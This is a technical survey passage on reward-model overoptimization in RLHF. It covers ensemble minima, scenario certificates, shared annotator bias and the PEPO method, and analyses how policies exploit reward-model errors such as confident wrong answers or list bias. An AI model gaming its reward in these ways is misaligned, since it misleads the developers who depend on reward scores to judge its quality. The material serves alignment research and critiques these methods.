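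If the members are drawn independently from a distribution of reward models whose average is the true reward, the error of their mean shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number. With five members, the bound on the loss is about 2.2 times smaller than with one. But the constant in the bound depends on the KL weight, because the error enters the optimal policy as exp(error / KL weight). This is why the policy in the earlier example shifted so abruptly to the flawed response when the weight fell from 2 to 1.

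Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work. If the ensemble's members all score lists or long summaries too highly, for example, averaging more members does not remove that bias. The theorem also does not apply to the minimum. Under the same assumptions, the lowest score falls further below the true reward as members are added, and it falls furthest for responses whose scores vary most across members.

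Their experiments, which used single reward models, also compared the reward each algorithm achieved with the highest possible at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit throughout, while PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, stayed well below it. To reach the same reward, PPO and GRPO therefore moved the policy further from the initial model than best-of-n did. This may help explain why the ensembles of Coste and colleagues were enough on their own for best-of-n but needed a KL penalty with PPO.

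### Caution before reinforcement learning

Developers can also be cautious earlier, by keeping the policy close to the initial model while it learns from a fixed set of preferences. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this caution can make later overoptimization worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model at three levels of caution using direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then continued training each version on the mean score from three reward models and measured its accuracy on GSM8K.

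Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by adding up the periods in which the learned reward had grown more than accuracy, relative to their starting values. The total was 31.1 at the lowest level of caution, 43.0 at the middle and 145.8 at the highest. They suggest that cautious training makes responses less varied, and that the policy then finds the reward models' weak spots sooner.

The evidence for this is thin. Three numbers fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, so the reported significance level of below 0.05 can't be right. For most of the training, the learned reward had grown less than accuracy, which is the opposite of overoptimization. The variety of responses, measured by entropy, was almost the same at all three levels of caution before the second stage, and the proof in the appendix implies that more caution increases entropy rather than reducing it. The more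 cautious versions also had a stronger penalty in the second stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of early caution from that of the penalty. The experiment gives a reason to test whether early caution helps later on, but it provides no evidence about training on an ensemble minimum.

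## Whether the scenario guarantee carries over to reward-model ensembles

Taking the lowest of five reward-model scores resembles the sampled worst-case program with N = 5, so the scenario theorem might cover it. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) lists the theorem's conditions: independent draws from a fixed distribution, a convex problem and a unique solution. The ensemble studies described so far don't claim a scenario certificate, and nobody seems to have checked whether they could. Conclusions below without a named source are deductions from the theorem, not published results.

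### What a new seed is a draw from

For an ensemble, the violation probability is the chance that one more reward model, trained the same way, would score the chosen policy below the lowest score it gets from the ensemble. Members usually differ only in their random seed, so given the dataset they are independent draws from the possible outcomes of one training procedure, as the theorem requires. The guarantee would then apply to a model trained on the same data with a new seed, but it would not cover how humans would judge the policy.

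In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preferences with the same settings but different random seeds, and the models gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. Part of this spread may be meaningless, because preference data do not determine each model's zero point.

Reward models trained with different seeds still share the same data. Suppose the annotators preferred confident answers whether or not they were right, and every model learns this preference from their comparisons. A policy that gives confident wrong answers can then have a true reward far below the certified level, even though no model trained with a new seed would score it below that level and its violation probability is therefore zero. In the earlier bound V + ρ, the distance ρ between the sampled distribution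 and the right one can be close to 1.

Varying the data helps to some extent. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave each comparison a random weight of 0 or 2, separately for each member, so every member learned from a different half of the data. This imitates chance variation in which comparisons the researchers collected, but not a bias that all annotators share. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also gives each member its own subset of the data, and treats the resulting rewards as independent estimates of the true reward. Members that differ only in their random seed are independent only given the data they share, so they can all repeat its errors. Members can also share errors from the same pretraining data, which according to Eisenstein and colleagues limits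 the diversity of reward models trained from it.

The distribution also has to stay fixed. Developers often collect new comparisons of the latest policy's responses and retrain their reward models on them, so the policy influences which reward models come next. Zhu and Han study this kind of feedback in general. Their certificate bounds the probability of a violation by ε under the distribution that the previous decision produced. They assume that moving the decision by a distance s changes this probability by at most L·s, for some constant L, so the bound weakens to ε + L·s once the new decision has changed the distribution. They also prove that repeated rounds of sampling and optimizing converge to a decision that is optimal for the distribution it produces, but only if decisions affect the distribution weakly enough.

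### What five members can certify

Suppose we ask only about the next seed and grant all the other conditions. The theorem then gives these limits on the violation probability, with β = 0.05:

| Free variables d | 5 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 6 | none | 0.46 |

The case d = 1 applies to a response fixed before training the ensemble, since the certified score is then the only variable. A policy that chooses at random among n possible responses to one prompt has n−1 free probabilities plus the certified score, so d = n. With six possible responses, a five-member ensemble gives no guarantee. A real language model has an astronomical number of possible responses to each of many prompts.

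Best-of-n sampling has a slightly stronger guarantee. If the list of responses doesn't depend on the ensemble, the earlier bound for n candidates applies and equals $n(1-\varepsilon)^5$ for five members. Setting this bound to 0.05 gives ε = 0.76 for the best of 64 responses and 0.92 for the best of 12,500. The certificate for best-of-64 is therefore consistent with three out of four new seeds scoring the chosen response below the ensemble minimum.

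Larger ensembles give a tighter bound, but few researchers train enough members. The largest ensemble that Gleave and Irving tested had 42, which would bound the violation probability at 6.9% for a response fixed in advance. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 members.

### A separate minimum for every response

Because developers normally take a separate minimum for each response, the quantity that training maximizes is

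$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\Big[\min_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big],$$

usually minus a KL penalty. With that penalty, the best policy depends on the lowest score of every possible response. Removing a member that gives the lowest score to any of them raises that score, and this changes the policy. Every member that is lowest somewhere is therefore a support constraint.

It takes few responses for this to include every ensemble member. If each of five members is equally likely to be lowest on any response, independently across responses, then every member is lowest at least once in 20 responses with probability 94%. The complexity is then N, and since ε(N) = 1, the certificate guarantees nothing.

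The counting argument also requires that adding a reward the policy already satisfies does not change the decision, and the per-response minimum breaks this condition. Suppose a policy's responses to two equally likely prompts each have a lowest score of 3, so the certified average is 3. A new member scores them 10 and 1. Its average is 5.5, so the policy already satisfies the new reward, yet the lowest scores become 3 and 1 and the certified average falls to 2.

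We could repair the condition by counting a new member as a violation whenever it scores any response below the current minimum, but the violation probability would then be close to 1. With 20 responses, under the same assumptions as before, a sixth member scores at least one of them lower than the other five do with probability 97%, so no correct certificate could bound the violation probability much below 1.

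The average of the minima is still a lower bound for the five existing members, but it has no certified relation to a sixth.

### Exact selection and gradient training

Best-of-n on a single prompt avoids both this problem and the need for convexity. There is only one chosen response, so taking one minimum per response is the same as taking one per policy. The search over the list is also exact. A new member that scores the chosen response at or above its current minimum can only lower the minima of the other candidates, so the choice stays the same. The certificates based on counting draws therefore apply. For N = 5, the limit is 0.76 if one member alone would have given the same response and score, and 0.89 if two are needed.

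Reinforcement learning meets neither the original conditions for the scenario guarantee nor the conditions for counting. Optimizing a neural network's weights is not a convex problem, and under gradient training a reward model in the ensemble can influence the final policy even if that policy already satisfies the model's constraint.

### What survives, and how selection breaks it

One guarantee carries over to ensembles with few conditions. If a response is chosen without looking at the scores, a new member exchangeable with the N existing ones scores it below the ensemble minimum with probability at most 1/(N+1), by the earlier argument about setting one draw aside. For five members, the bound is about 17%.

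The guarantee fails as soon as the ensemble's scores help select the response, because the selection favours responses that the existing members happen to overrate. We can work out the effect in a simple case. Suppose n responses are equally good and every score is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so that all differences are noise. If we pick the response with the highest minimum over five members, a sixth member scores it below that minimum with the following probability:

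| Number of candidates n | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 64 | 60% |
| 12,500 | 86% |

The best-of-64 bound from the previous calculation is nearly exact here. The probability that a sixth member scores the chosen response lower exceeds 0.76 in just under 5% of samples.

This example assumes that the members' errors are independent, which is the most favourable case for an ensemble. If all the members made the same errors, the sixth would agree with the other five and the table would look much better, but the response would be no better. Agreement with a new seed is therefore a poor measure of whether a response is good.

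### Errors that all members share

Afrin and Shihab, in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out in August 2026 how shared errors affect an ensemble. They write a member's score for a response as true quality plus a constant for the prompt plus an error. Suppose J members have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ (here a correlation, no longer a distance between distributions). The variance of the average error is then

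$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

The effective size $J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent members whose average would be as accurate as the ensemble's. Five members with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Adding more doesn't help much, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

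The same model predicts how much the members will disagree. If we measure disagreement by the variance of their scores for one response, and they share the same constant for each prompt, its expected value is σ²(1−ρ)(J−1)/J. For five members with σ² = 1:

| Correlation ρ | Effective size | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
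| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The last two columns always add up to 1. As errors become more similar, the ensemble becomes less accurate and its members agree more. Someone who took agreement as a sign of reliability would most trust the ensemble in the bottom row, which is the least accurate.

No statistic of the scores can reveal an error that every member shares. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any function h of the response to the true quality, and subtracting it from every member's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, if h is a 2-point bonus for lists, we can't tell from the scores whether lists really are 2 points better or every member overrates them by 2 points.

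This applies to the minimum as much as to the mean, since it leaves every individual score unchanged. If each member's error consists of a shared part c and an individual part $u_i$, the lowest score is

$$\min_i\,(q+c+u_i)=q+c+\min_i u_i,$$

where q is the true quality. The shared part passes through in full, so taking the minimum only changes how the individual parts count.

Afrin and Shihab measured the effective size of an ensemble of four reward models from three families and found it equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. They measured errors relative to another reward model, whose own mistakes look like errors that all four share, so the real figure may be somewhat higher.

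### How search exploits the remaining error

The variance describes a typical response, but optimization looks for unusual ones. Afrin and Shihab analyze best-of-K sampling with the average score. If errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large ones are no more likely than under a Gaussian distribution with variance v, an error exceeds s with probability at most $e^{-s^2/2v}$. Among K responses, the expected number of errors this large is at most K times that, which becomes small once s exceeds $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$. They prove that

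$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{average score}-\text{true quality}\big]\ \le\ \text{prompt constant}+\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

for the selected response, and that its quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most $2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average.

With Gaussian errors of variance 1 and K = 32, the square root is 2.6 for a single reward model, 2.0 for five with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.2 for five independent ones. For the five correlated models, raising K from 32 to 12,500 increases the square root from 2.0 to 3.4. Exploitable error therefore grows slowly with the amount of search if the assumption about large errors holds.

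That assumption is strong, and knowing the variance does not establish it. In the earlier example, one response in a thousand has a flaw that earns it 10 undeserved points, so the variance of the error is only 0.1. With v = 0.1, the formula would limit the overstatement to about 1.2 for K = 1,000. But best-of-1,000 finds a flawed response 63% of the time and then overstates its quality by 10.

The proofs cover the mean and other fixed weighted averages, not the minimum. The first bound still holds for the minimum, which never exceeds the mean and so can't overstate a response's quality by more than the mean does. The bound on lost quality does not carry over in this way, because a single member that badly underrates the best candidate can stop the minimum from selecting it, even if the other members are right and the average error is small.

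Afrin and Shihab also extend the bounds to searches that adapt to earlier scores, provided the error assumption holds at every step given everything before it. They acknowledge that this condition can fail when a policy keeps training against the ensemble.

### Measuring shared error from outside

Detecting shared errors requires information about quality beyond the ensemble's own scores. Afrin and Shihab call the source of this information an anchor, and a common choice is a stronger reward model. But if the anchor has random errors with variance τ², subtracting its score from every member's score adds the same error to all of them. This raises the estimated covariance between any two members by τ², which looks exactly like a shared error of the ensemble.

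Their remedy subtracts one anchor's score from the members' scores, separately subtracts a second anchor's score from the same members' scores, and computes the covariance between the two sets of differences. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors, the anchors' errors cancel on average, leaving the true covariance of the members' errors. One suitable pair of anchors is a program that checks the answer exactly and a separate reward model.

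Outside mathematics and code, a good pair of anchors may be hard to find. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts. Anchors can also share the ensemble's errors. If both anchors overrate lists just as the members do, the bonus for lists cancels out of the differences and the method does not detect it.

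The paper also turns this into a certificate for any way of combining scores that is fixed in advance, including the minimum. It takes pairs of responses to the same prompt, estimates the variance of the combined score's error from two anchors, adds a margin for sampling error, and derives a limit on how far search can exploit the error. The certificate assumes that all scores lie in a known range. When the researchers tried it with 80 pairs of responses to mathematics problems, the margin was 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was only 0.017. Every limit was as wide as the score range, so the certificate was valid but useless. They estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

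### How well disagreement tracks error

The theory shows that disagreement can miss errors completely, but how often it does so has to be measured. Gleave and Irving tested this in 2022 with reward models for summaries. They trained one model on all the available human comparisons, used it as an oracle to generate new labels, and trained ensembles on these labels. They could then compare each ensemble's disagreement with its error relative to the oracle.

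The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, and a correlation of 0.36 explains about 13% of the variation in error. These figures may be too favourable, because any mistake that the oracle shared with the ensemble counted as correct. The averaged preference probabilities were still well calibrated. When the ensemble gave a summary a 70% probability of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time.

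Gleave and Irving blame the shared pretrained model, but they extrapolate from their results to suggest that ensembles of thousands might be enough. If each doubling kept raising the correlation at the average rate seen between 3 and 42 members, 3,000 members would reach only about 0.54. Adding members also can't expose errors that they all inherit from the pretrained model.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four newer methods:

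- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a fixed language model
- an ensemble of eight adapters
- dropout, which switches off random parts of a single model
- a Bayesian final layer

The calibration error of the predicted preference probabilities was mostly below 0.1, and the confidence bounds were rarely badly wrong. No method was best throughout, and the choice of method mattered less than model size and the choice of starting model. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. The researchers attribute the small gains from larger models to overconfidence.

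These results are better than those of Gleave and Irving, but the question was easier. Calibration is an average over many comparisons, so it can be good even if the model is badly wrong about a rare kind of response. The measure for confidence bounds penalizes only bounds that are too narrow, so very wide ones pass automatically. The comparisons also came from a standard test set, not from a policy optimized against the reward model. The researchers left out such optimization to study the uncertainty estimates in isolation.

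In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on general preference data and measured how much they disagreed on ordinary chat and on unfamiliar material (mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese). The models disagreed about equally on all of it, although they should have disagreed more on the unfamiliar material. Differences in the models' zero points could explain part of this, since they add the same disagreement to every response. To correct for these differences, *RewardUQ* adopts the centring penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues, and calls the step crucial but often overlooked.

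### Helpful without a certificate

The best reply to these objections is that the method can be useful without a certificate. A KL penalty clearly helps, even though it doesn't certify true quality either. An ensemble only has to catch some errors that a single reward model would miss, and Coste and colleagues found that it does.

Sun and colleagues found that the minimum of a five-member ensemble was right 82.4% of the time on a standard test of reward models, slightly less often than a single model (82.9%) and clearly less often than the ensemble's mean (84.8%). However, the minimum helped in reinforcement learning. A policy trained on a single model reached its highest win rate against GPT-4o, 49.1%, after 640 steps and then declined, while one trained on the minimum peaked at 50.3% after 896 steps. The mean and the variance penalty also peaked after 896 steps, at 47.0% and 47.8%, so the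 later peak seems to come from using an ensemble rather than from taking the minimum. Differences of one to three points are too small to rank the rules with confidence.

The results of Banerjee and colleagues are stronger. They used a ten-member ensemble to train GPT-2, with a KL penalty that was heavier for responses on which the members disagreed. They trained 80 policies this way and 80 with an ordinary penalty, then scored all of them with a larger reward model. With the ordinary penalty, 29% of policies ended up worse than the initial model, compared with 5% with the weighted penalty, and the average score was about the same. This is direct evidence that disagreement can be informative, although the method uses it to weight the penalty and doesn't take the minimum reward across the ensemble. Their theoretical argument assumes that errors are independent across responses and average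 out to zero, so it doesn't cover errors such as a shared bias toward lists.

The advantage of the minimum over the mean is less clear. Afrin and Shihab compared them using five reward models and 32 candidate answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Selecting by the minimum gave a correct answer 10.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the mean and 7.5% for the best single model. The uncertainty was far larger than the gap between the minimum and the mean. The language model also rarely produced a correct answer, so the choice of rule could make little difference.

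### What would restore a certificate

A certificate for reward models needs many draws from a posterior that is at least roughly right. Hahami and colleagues argue for replacing each single score with a distribution over scores. That is a step in this direction, but certifying a policy also requires knowing how the errors on different responses vary together. If the errors on 1,000 responses are independent, they largely cancel in the average, but if they are all the same, the average is as uncertain as a single score. The distribution for each response can be identical in both cases.

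The Bayesian final layer in *RewardUQ* keeps the rest of the network fixed and puts a Gaussian posterior on the last layer's weights θ. The score of a response is θ·z, where z is the vector the network computes to represent that response. A policy's average score then depends only on its average z, just as a return depended only on the expected feature counts. Drawing a new reward function takes almost no time because it only requires drawing a new θ. If z has 1,000 entries, the 2008 theorem requires about 21,000 draws for ε = β = 0.05, which is feasible. This works only if the program computes the policy's average score under each sampled reward function and then takes the minimum of those averages, rather than taking a minimum for each response.

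Developers still couldn't find the exact optimum over all policies for a language model, but they can freeze a trained policy and test it on fresh draws, as described earlier. If the posterior is Gaussian, they don't need the draws, because the earlier percentile formula gives the certified level directly. Each average score is estimated from a finite number of responses, so the test should use a lower confidence bound for it, as *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for performance on sampled tasks.

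Here too, the posterior may be wrong. To save computation, *RewardUQ* omits weights, each at most one quarter, from the formula for the posterior. Where the data outweigh the prior, this makes the standard deviations at most half as large as the full formula would. A fixed network can also lack any feature that separates confident wrong answers from right ones, and then no draw of θ will penalize the wrong ones.

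Developers can avoid assumptions about the posterior by sampling human judgments directly. They freeze the policy, draw new prompts at random and have people check the responses. If the reviewers find nothing unacceptable in 59 responses, the policy's rate of unacceptable responses to such prompts is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. This bounds how often the policy fails, not the probability that it optimizes the wrong reward. The bound holds whatever errors the reward models made, including shared ones, but it relies on reviewers who can recognize a bad response.

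## Guarantees proved directly for the minimum over an ensemble

A guarantee for an ensemble minimum can also be proved without the scenario approach. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) bound how far a policy built from such a minimum can fall short under the true reward. The ensemble members in their method, PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), share no training data, unlike those of Coste and colleagues.

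### The algorithm

PEPO has no separate reward model. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which reads the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty backwards, so that any policy π has an implied reward:

$$r_\pi(x,y)=(\text{KL weight})\times\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

up to a constant for each prompt. DPO trains the policy so that differences in implied reward explain the recorded preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. PEPO then works as follows:

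1. Split the comparisons into L disjoint parts of equal size.
2. Train one policy on each part. The loss adds a small positive shift to the difference in implied reward between the preferred and the rejected response, so a smaller difference is enough to explain the same preference.
3. Give every response the lowest reward that any of the L policies implies for it, and take the best policy for these worst-case rewards.
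4. Draw responses from that policy by rejection sampling.

The third step needs no training. When the lowest implied reward goes into the formula for the best policy, π₀ cancels and only the lowest of the L probabilities is left:

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\min_\ell \pi_\ell(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\min_\ell \pi_\ell(y'\mid x)}.$$

The full version also corrects each member's zero point by subtracting its average implied reward on the responses to the same prompt in the other members' data.

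The sum in the denominator runs over all possible responses, so nobody can compute it for a language model, but rejection sampling makes computing it unnecessary. Suppose two members give three responses the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The minima are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. We draw a response from the first member and accept it with probability equal to its minimum divided by the first member's probability, which is 1/3 for the first response and 1 for the others. The probabilities of accepted responses are then exactly proportional to the minima. A draw is accepted with probability 0.6, the sum of the minima, so sampling takes longer when the members disagree more. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" if it reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

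### Why the number of members grows only logarithmically

The minimum is a safe estimate only if at least one member underestimates. The lemma used to show this comes from work on bandits. *Batch Ensemble for Variance Dependent Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (Cassel, Levy and Mansour, 2024) splits the observed losses of each option into batches and uses the lowest batch average. A low estimate of a loss is optimistic, which is useful there because it encourages exploration. PEPO applies the lemma to the probability that people prefer one response to another, where a low estimate is cautious.

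Suppose a member's training data contain n comparisons of responses A and B, and A wins k of them. The obvious estimate of A's chance of winning is k/n, but it can be too high nearly every time. If the true probability is 0.99 and n = 10, A wins all ten comparisons with probability 0.90, making the estimate 1. Cassel and colleagues instead use k/(n+2), which can't exceed 10/12 here. They show that this estimate has at least a 1/4 chance of being at or below the true probability, whatever n and the true probability are. PEPO's shift is meant to turn k/n into k/(n+2).

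Since the members' data are independent, all L of them overestimate with probability at most (3/4)^L. This is slightly less than $e^{-2L/7}$, because −ln(3/4) is 0.288 and 2/7 is 0.286. With |X| prompts and |A| responses to each, there are |X||A|² combinations of a prompt and an ordered pair of responses. Adding up their failure probabilities and requiring the total to be at most δ gives

$$L\ \ge\ \frac72\,\ln\frac{|X|\,|A|^2}{\delta}.$$

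For 1,000 prompts, 100 responses to each and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 19.1 and the ensemble needs L = 67 members. Ten times as many prompts would add only eight members, and ten times as many responses per prompt would add 16. If the estimates were distributed symmetrically around the truth, each would be too low with probability one half, and 28 members would be enough.

### A gap in the proof

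The lemma holds for a single frequency, but Barla and colleagues apply it as if a policy could match the lowered frequency of every pair separately, which it can't. If A and B each win one of two comparisons, the lowered estimate is 1/4 both for A beating B and for B beating A. But the probabilities a policy implies for these two events add to 1, so lowering one raises the other. Different pairs also constrain each other. A policy over 100 responses has 99 free probabilities per prompt but must fit 4,950 pairs. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, no policy reproduces all three frequencies.

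Another problem is pairs that a member has never seen, where a cautious method should be most cautious. The lemma sets their estimate to 0/2, which is low enough, but training puts no such limit on the policy, and according to the proof, the policy's value for these pairs is arbitrary.

A weaker result may still be true. With plenty of data on every pair, a member's fitted reward should be too low about as often as too high, so at least one of many members would very probably underestimate. But the published proof doesn't establish this, and the constant 3.5 depends on it. The theorem below assumes the pessimism lemma.

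### Concentrability and the main theorem

A cautious policy needs good data only about good responses. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains why for an agent that must choose one of several options using a fixed dataset. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, every estimate must be accurate, because one badly overrated option is enough to mislead it. If it instead picks the option with the highest lower bound, it does worse than the best option by at most the uncertainty about that best option.

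The same argument works for PEPO. Let the value of a policy be its expected true reward minus the KL penalty, and let π* be any policy we would like to match. If the worst-case reward r⁻ never exceeds the true reward r*, the value of π_out is at least what r⁻ gives it, and that is at least what r⁻ gives π*, because π_out is the best policy for r⁻. So

$$\text{value}(\pi^*)-\text{value}(\pi_{\text{out}})\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[r^*-r^-\big].$$

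(The actual proof measures both rewards relative to the average response in the data.) Only underestimates of the responses that π* gives matter. How large these are depends on how often such responses occur in the data, and the single-policy concentrability coefficient measures this:

$$C^*=\sum_x \Pr(x)\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)},$$

where π_data is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. The all-policy coefficient is the largest value that this expression takes for any policy. In one of the paper's small experiments, three responses to a single prompt appear with probabilities 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03, and the second is the best. A policy that always gives the second has C* = 1/0.93, or about 1.08. The all-policy coefficient is 1/0.03, or about 33, because of a response that no good policy would choose. Guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on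 the larger number.

With M comparisons, true rewards between 0 and R, and L set by the formula above, the theorem bounds the loss of value, with probability at least 1−δ, by a multiple of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R}\,|X|\,|A|^2\,\ln(1/\delta)}{M}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and powers of R. A second bound falls in proportion to 1/M instead of 1/√M, which is better for a large KL weight. Neither requires knowing π_data. Two earlier cautious methods do need it, at least approximately: χ²PO, which adds a stronger penalty for leaving the initial model, and SFT+DPO, which adds a term for imitating known responses.

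For the case with 67 members, C* = 2, R = 1 and a loss of at most 0.1, the bound requires about 16 billion comparisons, even if we set all the omitted factors to one. The proof squares an error that already contains $e^R$, so the factor should probably be $e^{2R}$.

Adding members makes the estimates worse because each member trains on less of the data. In the proof, the average squared error grows with L². Splitting the data accounts for one factor of L, and the other comes from a loose step that could probably be avoided. Barla and colleagues conclude that L should be the smallest number that makes the minimum cautious enough.

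### Two or three members in practice

The experiments tested PEPO on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The ensemble members shared one frozen model and differed only in small adapters. The training data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with responses from various language models and GPT-4's scores for those responses. Llama-3-70B-Instruct then compared how each trained model and its initial model responded to AlpacaEval2's 805 prompts.

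DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell clearly for every base model. PEPO's rose and levelled off, with three members for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. For the latter, adding members lowered the win rate. At each method's best epoch, the win rates were:

| | PEPO | χ²PO | SFT+DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

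The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, but they reflect only the choice of prompts, since all runs used the same random seed. Part of the stability may also simply come from fewer training steps. Each member sees 1/L of the data, so it takes 1/L as many steps per epoch as DPO, and a decline that depends on the number of steps would appear later. Useful controls would be a DPO run with the same number of steps and a run that averages the members instead of taking their minimum.

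The theory doesn't explain why so few members were enough. With three members, the lemma's upper bound on the probability that all of them overestimate a given pair is 0.42, which is too high to give a useful guarantee over thousands of pairs at once. Even in a test with a single prompt and 20 possible answers, the formula requires 32 members at δ = 0.05, while three worked best. Each UltraFeedback prompt has one comparison, which goes to a single member, so the other members have no data on that pair and must generalize from other prompts. The proof treats every pair separately, so it doesn't account for this generalization.

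The main experiments also didn't use the policy in the theorem. As training went on, the members' responses overlapped less, rejection sampling hit its limit of about 16 attempts per answer, and evaluation took about 80 hours on one GPU. The researchers therefore took the minimum for each token (a word or piece of a word) and rescaled after every token, which took 1.25 hours on the same type of GPU. This token rule can be less cautious than the theorem's whole-response rule, although the researchers argue in an appendix that it is even more cautious. Suppose both members start a response with A or B with equal probability. After B they agree completely, and after A their minima sum to only 0.1. The whole-response rule starts with A about 9% of the time (0.05 out of 0.55), whereas the token rule does so half the time, because rescaling after each token removes the penalty for later disagreement.

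### How this differs from a scenario certificate

For the same 1,000 prompts and 100 responses, the sampled worst-case program has 99,001 free variables, and the 2008 theorem asks for about two million sampled rewards at ε = β = 0.05. PEPO's formula asks for 67 members. The two guarantees concern different things:

| | Scenario certificate | PEPO |
|---|---|---|
| What is random | Rewards drawn from a posterior | The preference data, given one true reward |
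| What the guarantee covers | All but a fraction ε of reward hypotheses | The true reward, for every prompt and pair of responses |
| How the required number grows | In proportion to 1/ε and roughly to d | With the logarithm of the number of prompts and pairs |
| Main assumptions | Independent draws, convex problem, correct posterior | Finite prompts and responses, Bradley–Terry preferences, independent data for each member |
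| Result | A certified return t | A limit on the loss compared with π*, up to unknown factors |

The numbers differ because the two analyses make different assumptions about how the true reward relates to the draws. If the true reward is one more draw from the posterior, then under the earlier 1/(N+1) bound it can fall below all 67 draws with probability up to 1.5%, even for a policy fixed in advance. PEPO's members instead scatter around a fixed truth, and the chance that 67 independent estimates all land above it is about 4 in a billion. This is small enough to cover all ten million combinations at once, so the guarantee holds whichever policy the optimizer selects, even though the minimum is taken separately for each response.

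*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out preferences instead of an ensemble. It first calibrates a prediction set to contain a new preference label with probability at least, for example, 99%. It then keeps every reward difference under which that set would contain the label with probability at least 90%. The true difference lies outside the kept range at most 10% of the time, since otherwise labels would miss the prediction set more than 1% of the time. Training then guards against the worst differences in the range. The coverage is an average over new prompts, whereas PEPO's is meant to hold for all of them together. If the Bradley–Terry preference probabilities are off by 0.01 on average, the 10% limit doubles to 20%. The wide ranges can also bias the policy, however many unlabelled prompts the final training uses. On one dataset, the method predicted preferences with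 66.6% accuracy, against 66.5% for DPO.

### Disjoint data and biased labels

Splitting the data makes the members' sampling errors independent but, like the random weights of Gleave and Irving, does not remove any bias that all annotators share. The "true" reward in PEPO's theorem is whichever reward generated the labels. Suppose A is better than B only 40% of the time, but biased annotators prefer it 70% of the time. With 20 comparisons per member, a member's lowered estimate is at or below 0.4 with probability about 0.005, so at least one of 67 members has an estimate that low 29% of the time, by luck. With 100 comparisons each, the chance is below one in a million. As the data grow, the ensemble becomes less likely to reveal the mistake. The held-out labels that LatentCP-DPO uses for calibration would have the same bias.
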